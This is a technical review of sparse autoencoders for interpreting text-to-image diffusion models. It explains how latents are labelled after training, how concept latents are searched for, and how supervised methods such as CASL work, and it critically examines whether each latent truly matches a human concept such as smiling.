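# Aligning sparse autoencoder latents with human concepts in diffusion image generators

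## How diffusion image generators and sparse autoencoders work

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image generators work this way. The model computes millions of intermediate numbers along the way, which have no labels because the people who train it don't decide which numbers represent "dog" or "smiling". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that represents those numbers using only a few of its thousands of units, called latents. Researchers hope that many latents match concepts, meaning visual properties that people can name and judge present or absent. Aligning latents with concepts means finding such matches or training the SAE to produce them. It does not refer to aligning an AI system with human goals.

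### From noise to an image

Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. In the recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the trainer takes an image x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As t grows, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. On this schedule, the original image retains only about 0.6 percent of its strength at step 1,000. The network takes xₜ and t as input and estimates the noise ε. Training minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the true noise. The network uses the same weights at every step.

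To generate an image, the sampler draws pure noise and applies the network again and again. Each pass, or denoising step, removes part of the predicted noise. The sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a small dose of fresh noise at every step but the last, so the same starting noise can end in quite different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, took the fresh noise out. Their deterministic sampler, DDIM, uses the same trained network with this update:

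xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

Here ε̂ is the predicted noise and x̂₀ is the clean image implied by that prediction, (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ. The sampler estimates the finished picture and then puts back slightly less noise than there was before. None of these steps is random, so the starting noise determines the result. Researchers studying a latent can therefore run the generator twice from the same noise, change the latent in one run, and attribute any difference between the two pictures to that change.

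A real photograph has no starting noise, so researchers compute it by running DDIM backwards, a procedure called DDIM inversion. The step from xₜ₋₁ back to xₜ requires the noise prediction at xₜ, but xₜ is not yet known. Inversion therefore uses the prediction at xₜ₋₁ instead. This assumes that predictions at adjacent steps are close, as they are when the steps are many and small (*Inversion-DPO*, 2025). Song and colleagues measured the error after converting small photographs from CIFAR-10 to noise and back. The mean squared error was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. For pixel values between 0 and 1, these correspond to typical errors of about 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01.

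In later tests, the leftover error can be mistaken for an effect of the latent. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) inverted and reconstructed portraits without editing them. The average similarity between input and output, measured with a face-recognition network, was 0.943, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Inside the denoiser

Most of the diffusion models studied with SAEs use a U-Net to predict the noise. The first half of the U-Net shrinks the image to progressively coarser grids, with a longer vector at each grid position, and the second half expands the grid again. The middle layer, where the grid is smallest, is called the bottleneck, and its activations make up h-space. In this report, an activation is the vector that a layer produces at one image position and one denoising step.

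The name h-space comes from *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022), in which Kwon, Jeong and Uh added a learned shift to the bottleneck during generation without changing the trained models. A shift for "smiling" worked on different faces. Scaling it up or down changed the size of the smile, a negative scale reversed it, and adding two shifts changed two attributes together. Kwon and colleagues applied the shift only where the update computes x̂₀, because shifting the predicted noise in both terms makes the two changes nearly cancel. This method takes two passes through the U-Net per step, and it may not be essential. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) compared h-space edits with and without it and found that rescaling the shift instead gave very similar pictures.

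Directions in h-space can carry meaning, which is why several SAE studies begin there. But a U-Net also has skip connections, which copy feature maps from its shrinking half directly to its expanding half. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that some information therefore bypasses the bottleneck, so an SAE trained on h-space has no access to it.

The same survey helps distinguish two meanings of "latent". Many current generators are "latent diffusion" models, which denoise a compressed version of the image, for instance a grid of 64 × 64 positions with 4 numbers each. A separate decoder then turns the result into pixels. People call this compressed space the latent space, but it is unrelated to the latents of an SAE.

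Text enters through cross-attention. At each position of the feature map, a cross-attention layer compares the activation with the vectors of the words in the prompt, averages the word vectors, weighted by how well they match, and adds the result to the activation. In SDXL Turbo, a generator that needs only one to four denoising steps, this happens in 11 groups of layers (transformer blocks) spread over both halves of the network and the bottleneck. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on four of these blocks. Their SAEs reconstruct what a block adds to the activation (its output minus its input), whereas those of He and colleagues reconstruct the full bottleneck activation, so two SAEs for the same generator may describe different things.

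Some newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which splits the noisy image into patches and passes them through layers of equal width. This design has no bottleneck and therefore no h-space, so researchers have to choose which layer to use. Surkov and colleagues chose layer 18 of FLUX Schnell and could steer images with the resulting latents, though they present this only as a first indication.

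### Why single neurons mix several concepts

The individual numbers in an activation, called neurons, tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. This is why reading neurons one by one, though simpler than using an SAE, mostly fails.

The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is superposition, the idea that a network stores concepts as directions in activation space and stores more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could store three concepts, with glasses along (1, 0), a beard along (0, 1) and a smile along (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron's activation is then 1 for glasses and 0.6 for a smile, so it is a poor guide to either, even though each concept has a definite direction.

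Real layers have room for far more directions. Surkov and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a space of d dimensions holds at least exp(dε²/8) unit vectors whose pairwise dot products do not exceed ε. Their activations have 1,280 dimensions, so if any two directions can overlap by up to 0.3, the space holds at least about 1.8 million of them. Concepts with overlapping directions interfere with one another when they occur together. The arrangement still works as long as each image contains only a few of the concepts, a property that sparse autoencoders exploit.

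### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long code s, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code:

s = σ(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = D s + b

E and D are matrices, b and c are bias vectors, and the SAE learns all four during training. The function σ makes most entries of s zero. Each entry of s is called a latent and has a corresponding column of D, called its decoder direction. The SAE adds this column to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value. The code s is much longer than the activation. The main SAEs of Surkov and colleagues use 5,120 latents for an activation of 1,280 numbers, and the default setting of He and colleagues uses 65,536 latents for an activation of 512 numbers.

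In the older design, which He and colleagues use, σ is a ReLU: it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The loss has two terms,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (|s₁| + |s₂| + …)

where the squared reconstruction error pushes the code to keep information and the sum of absolute values, the L1 penalty, pushes latents towards zero. Counting the active latents would be a more direct penalty, but a count gives gradient-based training nothing to follow.

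Suppose the activation in the two-neuron layer is (1.2, 1.6) and the SAE has the three directions from before. It can rebuild the activation from the first two, with latents of 1.2 and 1.6 and a total size of 2.8, or from the direction (0.6, 0.8) alone, with a latent of 2. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours a dictionary that contains the third direction and a code that uses it. All directions need the same length; otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling a column of D and halving its latent. Surkov and colleagues rescale their directions to length one after every training step.

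They also drop the L1 penalty. Their SAEs use TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so that the researcher fixes the number of active latents directly. In the toy layer, an encoder whose rows equal the three directions gives the scores 1.2, 1.6 and 2. With k = 1 only the 2 survives, and the reconstruction is again exact. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, use BatchTopK, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs at once. A crowded part of an image can then use more latents than a patch of blank wall, as long as the average stays at the chosen number, 50 out of 3,840 in their case. (Each of their codes covers several denoising steps, a design that belongs with the question of when a latent acts.)

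These SAEs process each position in a layer's feature map separately, rather than the whole image at once. A map has H × W positions, and each supplies one training vector to the same encoder and decoder. The maps in Surkov and colleagues measure 16 × 16, which makes 256 vectors per image, and their 1.5 million generated images yielded 384 million vectors for each block. Each latent therefore has a map showing where in the image it is active, which is useful for a concept like "dog". For a judgement about the whole image, such as whether the person is smiling, researchers have to choose how to reduce the 256 values to one.

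Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, as the share of their variation that the reconstruction captures. A score of 100 percent means a perfect copy, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always returning the average activation. With 10 active latents out of 5,120, Surkov and colleagues reached 73.7 percent at one block in the shrinking half and 58.8 percent at the block in the bottleneck. Allowing 20 active latents raised these figures to 78.8 and 66.5 percent, which still leaves a sizeable part of the variation uncaptured.

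The other measure is the number of dead latents, those that have stopped responding to anything. Surkov et al. count a latent as dead if it stays at zero over the last 10 million training examples. They add a small loss term that trains dead latents to help reconstruct what the live ones miss, and they found no dead latents at the end of training. He et al. instead report the share of latents whose average activation exceeds a threshold, which is about 1.1 percent in their default setting, or some 700 out of 65,536. They take a low share as a sign of a sparse code. That may be right, but the latents below the threshold can include both dead ones and ones that respond strongly to one rare thing.

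The loss contains activations, reconstructions and the sizes of latents, but no term for "smiling", "dog" or any other human concept, and shuffling the latents doesn't change it. As Yeung and colleagues observe, the reconstruction loss determines what the dictionary represents, and it favors whatever reduces squared error the most. A smile fills a small part of a portrait, so representing it may reduce the error only a little. A smile also comes with changes to the cheeks, the eyes and the shape of the face, which is why He and colleagues call it entangled. If these nearly always occur together, one latent for the whole group gives a lower loss than a separate latent for each part. A larger dictionary can instead spread one concept over several latents (feature splitting). Latents can fail to match concepts even in the toy layer, where a man with glasses at strength 1.2 and a beard at strength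 1.6 produces the activation (1.2, 1.6), which the SAE encodes as a smile.

### Three claims in one word

Saying that a latent is aligned with smiling can mean up to three separate things. The reading claim is that the latent is active when a smile is present and inactive otherwise. The writing claim is that changing the latent changes the smile. The exclusivity claim is that changing the latent changes little else and that no other latent represents the smile. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, as an imaginary portrait generator shows.

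Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a latent that is active in every smiling portrait and in no others. It meets the reading criterion, because its activity shows whether the person is smiling. It fails the writing criterion, because the later layers get their information about the mouth through a skip connection, so setting the latent to zero leaves the smile in place and only shifts the colour of the background. It also fails the exclusivity criterion, because a neighbouring latent for visible teeth rises and falls with the same smiles.

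Another latent might be active on party scenes, whether or not the guests look happy. Adding its direction to a neutral portrait makes the person smile but also adds a paper hat. This latent produces smiles but does not detect them, and its effect is not exclusive to smiling. A milder case appears in the experiments of He and colleagues. A classifier that used only the top-ranked latent for smiling was right 67.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Yet a shift based on that same latent moved the smile score about four and a half times as far as it moved the average unrelated attribute. They had ranked the latents by their weight in producing the edit, so another latent may detect smiles better.

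Exclusivity is only worth testing in a latent that already responds to the concept or affects it in the image, because a latent unrelated to the concept can also pass. An SAE that explains 74 percent of the variance leaves out 26 percent, and the smile might be in that remainder. If so, no latent carries it. Someone might still label a latent "smiling" after a glance at a few pictures, when it actually responds to pale backgrounds and is too weak to alter the image. That latent would meet both conditions for exclusivity, because changing it affects nothing else and no other latent carries the smile.

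## Labelling latents by what activates them

When an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, its latents have numbers but no names. Researchers name them afterwards from the images that activate them, which is called post-hoc labelling. They run the generator on many prompts, encode the activations, and sort the images for each latent by how active it was. Then they examine the top images, usually with a heatmap of where the latent was active, and write down what the images have in common. For example, latent 9 in one SAE for SDXL Turbo was found to respond to glasses and sunglasses, though the SAE was trained without any label for eyewear.

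The order of the images depends on how researchers turn the latent's map into a single number. Surkov and colleagues average the map over all 256 positions. An image where the latent has a value of 8 at two positions, say on a shirt button, scores 0.06, while an image where it has a value of 1 over a quarter of the picture scores 0.25. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the highest value in each image, which would rank the button image first.

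### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues disabled SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks one at a time and looked at how the images for five prompts changed. They then trained SAEs on the four blocks with the largest effect: down.2.1 in the downsampling half of the U-Net, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the upsampling half. For training, they used only images that the model generated in a single denoising step.

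One of their case studies uses a prompt for a cinematic picture of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue. For each block, they took the nine latents with the highest average activation and compared their heatmaps with other images that activate them strongly. Many of the latents in down.2.1 correspond to phrases in the prompt, while those in up.0.1 relate more to light and surfaces.

| Block | What some of its latents responded to | Suggested role | Image similarity, latents | Image similarity, neurons |
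|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | the sloth, the tuxedo, party decorations | composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | the left part of faces, people in the background | unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | suit buttons, collars, an animal's lower jaw | detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | light, shadow, animal hair | style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The last two columns show how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. For each latent, Surkov and colleagues drew 10 images at random from the top 5 percent and averaged the similarity of all pairs using CLIP, a network that places images and texts in a shared space. Random images score 0.57, and images from the same prompt score 0.89. The latents score higher than single neurons in every block, though only narrowly in mid.0.

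Surkov and colleagues offer the roles as a preliminary hypothesis, and some of the evidence doesn't depend on latents. Disabling all of down.2.1 changes the framing and the size and orientation of objects, while up.0.1 seems to add most of the colour and texture. Users of the model already called these two the composition and style blocks. The latents add some support for the role of up.0.1. If it deals with colour, the regions that activate one of its latents should be similar in colour. Their average distance from the latent's mean colour is 74, compared with about 85 in the other three blocks, on a scale that runs to 765.

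### Automatic labels

Naming 5,120 latents by eye takes a long time, so Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text. For each latent, they showed it a few unrelated images, then a series in which the latent's activity rose from about 10 to 90 percent of its maximum, and finally the strongest examples. With the activating images, they included copies that faded to white wherever the latent was inactive. They asked GPT-4o to name the common element in at most 15 words.

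Some of the labels, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" or "Yarn and Knitting Textiles", are easy to check, but two people might well disagree about whether a picture contains the "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The method also worked only for down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues found the labels unsatisfactory in the other blocks, where the latents have subtler effects.

Surkov and colleagues checked the down.2.1 labels in two ways. First, they measured the CLIP similarity between each label and its latent's top images. It averaged 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random images, and was fairly close to the 0.25 for an image generated from the label itself. Second, they generated images from the 100 captions closest in wording to each label and counted how often the latent was active. On average, the latent was active in at least one part of 60 percent of the images, compared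 with 6 percent in a random baseline. But the figure varied widely between latents, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. To explain the shortfall, they suggest that some labels are imprecise and that SDXL Turbo doesn't always draw what the caption describes. A latent that covers only part of the concept in its label would have the same effect.

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, studied a larger generator, the 12-billion-parameter diffusion transformer FLUX.1. (Dictionary learning covers methods, including SAEs, that rebuild data from a few items in a learned list.) They worked mostly with layer 18 of the Schnell version and trained each SAE on 30 million activations, about a thirteenth as many as were used for each SDXL Turbo SAE.

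In the first SAEs that Shabalin and colleagues trained, over 99 percent of the latents were dead, although the reconstructions captured more than 60 percent of the variance. A few dozen directions in FLUX.1's activation space hold most of the variance, and the live latents, fewer than 1,000 of them, were concentrated there. The researchers fixed this by whitening the activations, which means rotating them into uncorrelated components and rescaling each component to the same variance. An error in a component that originally had little variance then counts as much as an error in one that had a lot. After whitening, fewer than 30 percent of the latents were dead.

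Xu and colleagues saw a similar gap between reconstruction and usefulness when they compared 150 SAEs on two other diffusion transformers. Some SAEs reconstructed activations accurately but used few of their latents, which left little to label.

Shabalin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the labels and to score them. One copy was given the images that activated a latent most strongly, with the active regions in blue, and described the pattern they shared. A second copy was given one image at a time and rated from 0 to 1 how well the description fitted. The researchers compared three kinds of unit: the latents of an SAE with 64,000 latents and 64 active at a time, individual neurons, and the entries of a dictionary built by ITDA. ITDA goes through the data and adds an activation to the dictionary whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly, rather than training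 the dictionary by gradient descent.

Neurons generally scored lower than SAE latents and ITDA entries, although a few scored extremely well. SAE latents and ITDA entries received similar scores, but Shabalin and colleagues found a difference when they looked at the images. The ITDA entries tended to respond to colours, textures and regions, whereas the SAE latents responded more often to concrete objects such as hats and faces.

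The second copy of Gemini rated only images that activate the latent, so a latent that responds to one dog in ten could still get the top score for the description "dog". Shabalin and colleagues also warn that the procedure may pick up on simple properties such as colour.

### Searching for a concept

All of these methods start with a latent and find a name for it. Someone who wants to edit or remove dogs already has the name and must find the latent among several thousand. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, calls the first task feature-to-concept and the second concept-to-feature. Searching the automatic labels for "dog" may not find the right latent, because labels can be wrong and a latent that responds to dogs might be labelled as something else.

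Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, introduced a score that skips the labels. Their aim was to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion, and they worked with a version tuned on a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles. One SAE covered objects and another covered styles, with 20,480 latents each. The score needs two sets of images, one with the concept c and one without it. Let mᵢ(c) be the average activation of latent i on the first set and mᵢ(¬c) its average on the second. Then

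score(i, c) = mᵢ(c) / Σⱼ mⱼ(c) − mᵢ(¬c) / Σⱼ mⱼ(¬c)

where each sum runs over all latents. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) The first fraction is the latent's share of all activation on images with the concept, and the second is its share on the other images. Suppose a latent accounts for 0.06 of the total on pictures of dogs and 0.01 on pictures without dogs. Its score for "dog" is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. A latent that responds to the edges of every picture might have a share of 0.04 in both sets, which gives a score of 0.

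Cywiński and Deja computed the score separately at each denoising step and kept the latents above a threshold. Most latents scored close to zero. The threshold left one latent per step for styles and an average of 1.9 for objects. They checked the selected latents with heatmaps and GPT-4o. The latents for "butterfly" were active on the butterfly, whatever the background or style, and GPT-4o's descriptions of the "rabbit" latents mentioned faces, eyes and ears.

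Cywiński and Deja tuned the threshold for each object to make removal work well, so the figure of two latents partly reflects how many they needed to change. The model may represent more about an object than those two latents hold.

Because the formula subtracts the shares instead of dividing them, latents with large shares have an advantage. A latent with shares of 0.30 and 0.20 scores 0.10, twice as much as the dog latent above, even though the presence of a dog raises its share by only half and makes the dog latent's share six times as large. The formula also uses averages, so a latent that responds to half the dogs at double strength gets the same score as one that responds to all of them.

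Backgrounds can also distort the score. If most of the dog pictures show a lawn, a grass latent might have shares of 0.08 and 0.02 and score 0.06, ahead of the latent for dogs. Baker therefore calculates the score only inside the object's outline. He applies a segmentation model to each picture and counts a position only if more than half of its pixels belong to the object. This excludes the lawn from the dog pictures and the backgrounds from the comparison pictures. The separation may still be incomplete, since the self-attention layers in these blocks pass information between positions, and an activation inside the dog's outline can include information about the surrounding grass.

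Xu and colleagues search for latents with text, so they need no example pictures of the concept. For each latent, they take 64 images and cut out the patch around the position where the latent activates most strongly in each. They use SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, to turn each patch into a vector, and represent the latent by the weighted average of these vectors. To find a latent for "red dress", they turn the phrase into a vector in the same space and choose the latent whose average vector is closest.

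That latent may respond to dresses of any colour. Xu and colleagues therefore also subtract the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress", which leaves mostly the redness. In one of their examples, this removed a latent for dresses in general from the results. The search cannot find latents that were active in fewer than 64 of the images.

### What the strongest images leave out

Suppose the 20 images that most strongly activate a latent all show smiling people. These images can't establish that "smiling" is the right label, because a smile also raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes. The latent could respond to the mouth, cheeks or eyes, or to all three together. More smiling faces won't show which. We need images where these features appear separately, such as someone squinting into the sun with a straight mouth, and a list of top images is unlikely to include any.

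Something similar happened in the sloth picture. One latent was active on the string lights, which suggested the label "light chains", but the other images that activated it most showed many kinds of party decorations, so the label was too narrow. If those images had all contained string lights, the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

Top images also give little information about the middle of a latent's range. If a latent is active in 2,000 images, the 20 strongest make up 1 percent of them. The other 1,980 might show dogs, or anything furry, or carpets. The similarity scores in the table don't rule this out, because Surkov and colleagues drew those images from the top 5 percent, which would be 100 of the 2,000. Their labelling procedure covers more of the range, since GPT-4o also saw images that activated the latent less strongly, but a few images for each latent can't show what proportion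 of those weaker activations fit the label.

A third difficulty is feature splitting, in which several latents share one concept. Each can have an accurate label and still cover only part of the concept. For example, turning off one latent changed the type of suit the sloth wore, and turning off another changed its shirt. Turning off either of two other latents removed some of the string lights. If a researcher found only one of these two and labelled it "string lights", the label would be correct, but turning the latent off would still leave lights in the picture.

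*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical problems with splitting. Researchers have to search through combinations of latents to find the right set, and changing several overlapping latents is more likely to disturb related concepts. The paper uses Cywiński and Deja's score to define the opposite, feature centralization, in which one latent scores far higher for a concept than every other latent.

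The score is less reliable as a test for splitting, because two latents can get the same scores whether or not they split a concept. If two latents score 0.05 and 0.04 for "dog", they may divide up dogs, perhaps by breed or body part, or one may respond to dogs and the other to dog leads, which are common in pictures of dogs and rare elsewhere.

### Labels as hypotheses

Despite these problems, a label can still be useful as a hypothesis. Researchers can use top images to pick a few promising latents out of thousands with little effort, then change a latent during generation and check whether the picture changes as the label implies.

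Surkov and colleagues ran this kind of test on down.2.1. They gave SDXL Turbo an empty prompt, turned off all the latents in the block except one, and compared the resulting picture with that latent's label. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, almost as high as the 0.21 for the images that activate the latents most. GPT-4o wrote the labels without seeing the empty-prompt pictures, so this agreement is better evidence than another look at the top images.

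Other blocks show why the test is necessary. The mid.0 latents in the sloth example mostly had heatmaps and top images consistent enough to suggest a label, but changing these latents had very little visible effect. In up.0.0, the latents for suit buttons and collars changed the picture as expected, while a latent for pavilions did not. Shabalin and colleagues found that a latent's effect can also depend on the prompt. Their latent for anime style affected the image for "A cartoon" but not the one for "A person".

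In the terms used earlier, these labels may support a reading claim, but they don't settle the writing claim. Xu et al. make the same point about diffusion transformers. He et al. train latents to match concepts instead of labelling them afterwards, but still verify the match with a separate intervention step.

Calling labels hypotheses works less well as a defence against the problem of co-occurrence. If a latent represents all the changes that come with a smile, increasing it will produce a smile, raised cheeks and narrowed eyes together. The picture will seem to confirm the label "smiling", and only separate measurements of the mouth, cheeks and eyes could show that the label is too narrow.

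Researchers may also test the wrong latents. Xu and colleagues cite work on language models that distinguishes latents that respond to a concept from latents that produce it when changed. If the same split exists in image generators, a search based on top images will favour the first group. A latent that reliably adds smiles but is mostly active on party scenes may never be labelled "smiling", so nobody will test it for smiles.

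### Latents from an outside image encoder

The latents discussed so far come from SAEs that take a generator's own activations as input, but some studies of image generators use SAEs differently. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DINOv2, a separate network that turns finished images into vectors. They treated the SAE's 32,000 latents as concepts. They took 10,000 captioned images, had four generators produce new images from the captions, and ran both the real and the generated images through DINOv2 and the SAE, without examining the generators' internals.

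For each latent k, they compare its average activation on generated images, g, with its average on real ones, r:

δ(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g − r))

Equal averages give a δ of 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Either label requires the averages to differ by about 2.2. Because the formula uses the difference between the averages rather than their ratio, a latent whose averages are both below 2.2 can't cross either threshold, even if the concept never appears in the generated images.

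The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Some gaps were specific to one model; for example, Kandinsky left out a pan that the other three generators drew. Across all 32,000 concepts, the δ values of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

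An outside encoder makes this comparison possible because one dictionary can cover generators with different designs. Its latents, though, describe the generated pictures, not the activations inside the generator. A DINOv2 latent for palm trees is evidence that Stable Diffusion draws too many of them, but it doesn't show that Stable Diffusion has a latent for them. The DINOv2 latent's decoder direction also belongs to DINOv2's activation space, so adding it to a layer of the U-Net would make no sense.

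The method also cannot explain why a gap occurs. A generator might never represent the white space on a document, or might represent it in the middle layers and lose it later, and the finished pictures could look identical. Bohacek and colleagues add that their method will miss any concept that DINOv2 and the SAE represent poorly.

Shabalin and colleagues similarly argue that latents from SAEs applied to a generator's text encoder affect the text input that the image network receives, but are less likely to show the concepts that the network uses to generate the image.

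## Training the alignment between latents and concepts

With post-hoc labelling, a good match between a latent and a concept is partly luck, because the SAE's training does not encourage such matches. Supervised methods use the concept in training, for example as a pair of phrases or a label taken from the prompt. CASL (He et al.) leaves a trained SAE unchanged and learns which of its latents help produce an edit such as a smile. SAEmnesia (Cassano et al.) retrains the SAE so that a chosen latent responds more strongly to a chosen concept.

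### Asyrp, the method behind CASL

CASL builds on Asyrp (asymmetric reverse process), the name that Kwon and colleagues gave to their h-space editing method. With h for the bottleneck activation and Δh for the shift, its update is

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀(h + Δh) + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂(h)

In *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), the sampler shifts the activation only in the earliest and noisiest steps, runs normally for a while, and then adds a little fresh noise near the end. The edit comes early because the model generates the high-level content of a picture in those steps, according to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023).

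Finding Δh is harder, since no dataset lists the shift that makes a given face smile. Kwon and colleagues train a small network to produce the shift and judge it by the edited picture. If x is the original image and x′ the edited one, the loss is

λ₁ · (1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)) + λ₂ · ‖x′ − x‖₁

ΔI is the CLIP vector of the edited image minus that of the original, and ΔT is the CLIP vector of "smiling face" minus that of "face". The first term comes from DiffusionCLIP, an earlier editing method, and is zero when the image and the words change in the same direction. Because ΔT leaves out what the two phrases share, the term rewards adding a smile rather than making the image look more like a face. The second term is an L1 penalty that adds up the absolute pixel differences between the original and edited images, which discourages unnecessary changes.

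This training needs no labelled images, but it depends on CLIP. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), which shares an author with Asyrp, gives this need for outside supervision as a reason to look for directions without it.

CLIP may also arrange images differently from the generator. *ELROND* (2026) moved SDXL's text input in a straight line from "Person" to "Old person" while keeping the noise fixed. The people in the images aged smoothly, but the images' CLIP vectors followed a strongly curved path. Measurements on 700 paths between other pairs of concepts also showed strong curvature. On a curved path, the direction from the starting point changes with distance, so a shift that satisfies the CLIP term at one strength may not satisfy it at another. The experiment changed SDXL's text input, so the effect on shifts in h-space could be smaller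 or larger.

### The three stages of CASL

He and colleagues first train an SAE on h-space activations without any concept labels. The activations come from 50 steps in the noisier half of the process, between t = 999 and t = 500. At each step, they add a learned vector to the activation so that the encoder can adjust to the noise level. They freeze the SAE after about six hours of training on one GPU.

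The second stage replaces Asyrp's small network with a linear map that takes the SAE's code s as its input:

Δh = W_Δ s + b_Δ

Each latent has its own column of 512 numbers in W_Δ, which gives the shift per unit of that latent's activation. The vector b_Δ is the same for every image. The map treats each of the 64 positions in the 8 × 8 bottleneck grid separately. The denoiser then predicts the noise from h + Δh. This prediction gives an edited image, which goes into the same kind of loss that Kwon and colleagues used. Gradient descent adjusts only W_Δ and b_Δ. Each concept has its own map, which takes 1,000 real images and a few minutes to train.

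The supervision for each concept is therefore one pair of phrases. Most pairs are unsurprising, such as "person" and "person with blond hair", or "Dog" and "Puppy". But He and colleagues used "Church" and "snowy day" for snow on churches, and "Church" and "Wooden House" for wooden churches. Neither second phrase mentions a church, so part of ΔT points away from churches. The pixel penalty may preserve the building, but the CLIP term rewards making the image less like a church as well as adding snow or wood.

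In the third stage, He and colleagues rank the latents by the size of their weights in W_Δ, keep the top k (usually one), and drop the rest of the map along with b_Δ. For a single latent i with activation sᵢ and column wᵢ, the shift is

Δh = α · sᵢ · wᵢ

where α sets the strength. They present this stage as a check on the latent rather than as an editing tool.

Training on edits supports only part of what people usually mean by alignment. The CLIP term rewards a change in the smile, which supports the writing claim, that changing the latents changes the concept in the image. The pixel penalty gives some support to exclusivity, but it penalizes a changed pixel in the background as much as one in the mouth. CASL doesn't train for the reading claim, that the latents' activations show whether the concept is present, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the original face was already smiling.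 The second stage also freezes the SAE and learns only which latents to use and a new vector for each, so the latents respond to the same things before and after it.

He and colleagues also compare CASL with Asyrp, but they trained the two differently. They trained their version of Asyrp on 100 images and weighted the pixel penalty three times as heavily as the CLIP term. For CASL on faces, they used 1,000 images and weighted the CLIP term three times as heavily as the pixel penalty. A difference in the results could come from these settings as well as from the sparse latents.

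### Does the latent or the learned column carry the smile?

Steering with an SAE usually means adding a latent's decoder direction. CASL instead adds wᵢ, a vector learned afterwards with supervision from CLIP. The two vectors have the same dimension but serve different purposes, and they can point in unrelated directions. If steering with wᵢ produces a smile, the smile might therefore come from wᵢ alone and not from the latent.

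For example, suppose an activation consists of three numbers, for the smile, the mouth and the skin. Latent A is active on smiles, B on any mouth, and C on skin. Training with the CLIP loss has made each latent's column point towards smiling, and α is 10.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Learned column | Activation, neutral face | CASL shift, neutral face | Activation, smiling face | CASL shift, smiling face |
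|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smiles) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | (15, 0, 0) |
| B (mouths) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0, 0) | 2 | (8, 0, 0) | 2 | (8, 0, 0) |
| C (skin) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.3, 0, 0) | 3 | (9, 0, 0) | 3 | (9, 0, 0) |

Latent A is the only one that detects smiles, and it has the largest column. But it can't add a smile to the neutral face, because its activation there is zero and 10 × 0 × 0.5 = 0. B and C do add a smile, although they are unrelated to smiling. A's decoder direction, however, adds a smile to either face, while B's and C's decoder directions change the mouth and the skin.

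Something similar could happen in training, because a latent for smiles contributes nothing to the edit on a neutral face. Its column wᵢ isn't updated on that face either, since the gradient for wᵢ is proportional to sᵢ. Training on the faces where a smile has to be added most therefore favours latents that are active without one, such as a latent for closed lips or for the lower half of the face. This could be one reason the top-ranked latent for smiling was a weak detector of smiles.

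One shift in h-space can make many different faces smile, so any latent that is active on most faces could produce the edit if its column in W_Δ contained that shift. The term b_Δ could also produce the edit, without any latent. The loss depends only on the total shift, so it is the same whether the smile comes from W_Δ or b_Δ. Any part of the shift that b_Δ learned is lost in the third stage, and the ranking covers only the part in W_Δ.

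The steering strengths suggest that the top latent supplies little of the learned edit. During training, each latent's contribution has a multiplier of 1. To get a clear smile from the top latent alone, He and colleagues set the multiplier, α, to 128. They used 64 for big noses and 160 for arched eyebrows, and chose the values by looking at edited images. If one latent had provided most of the smile during training, a much smaller α should have been enough.

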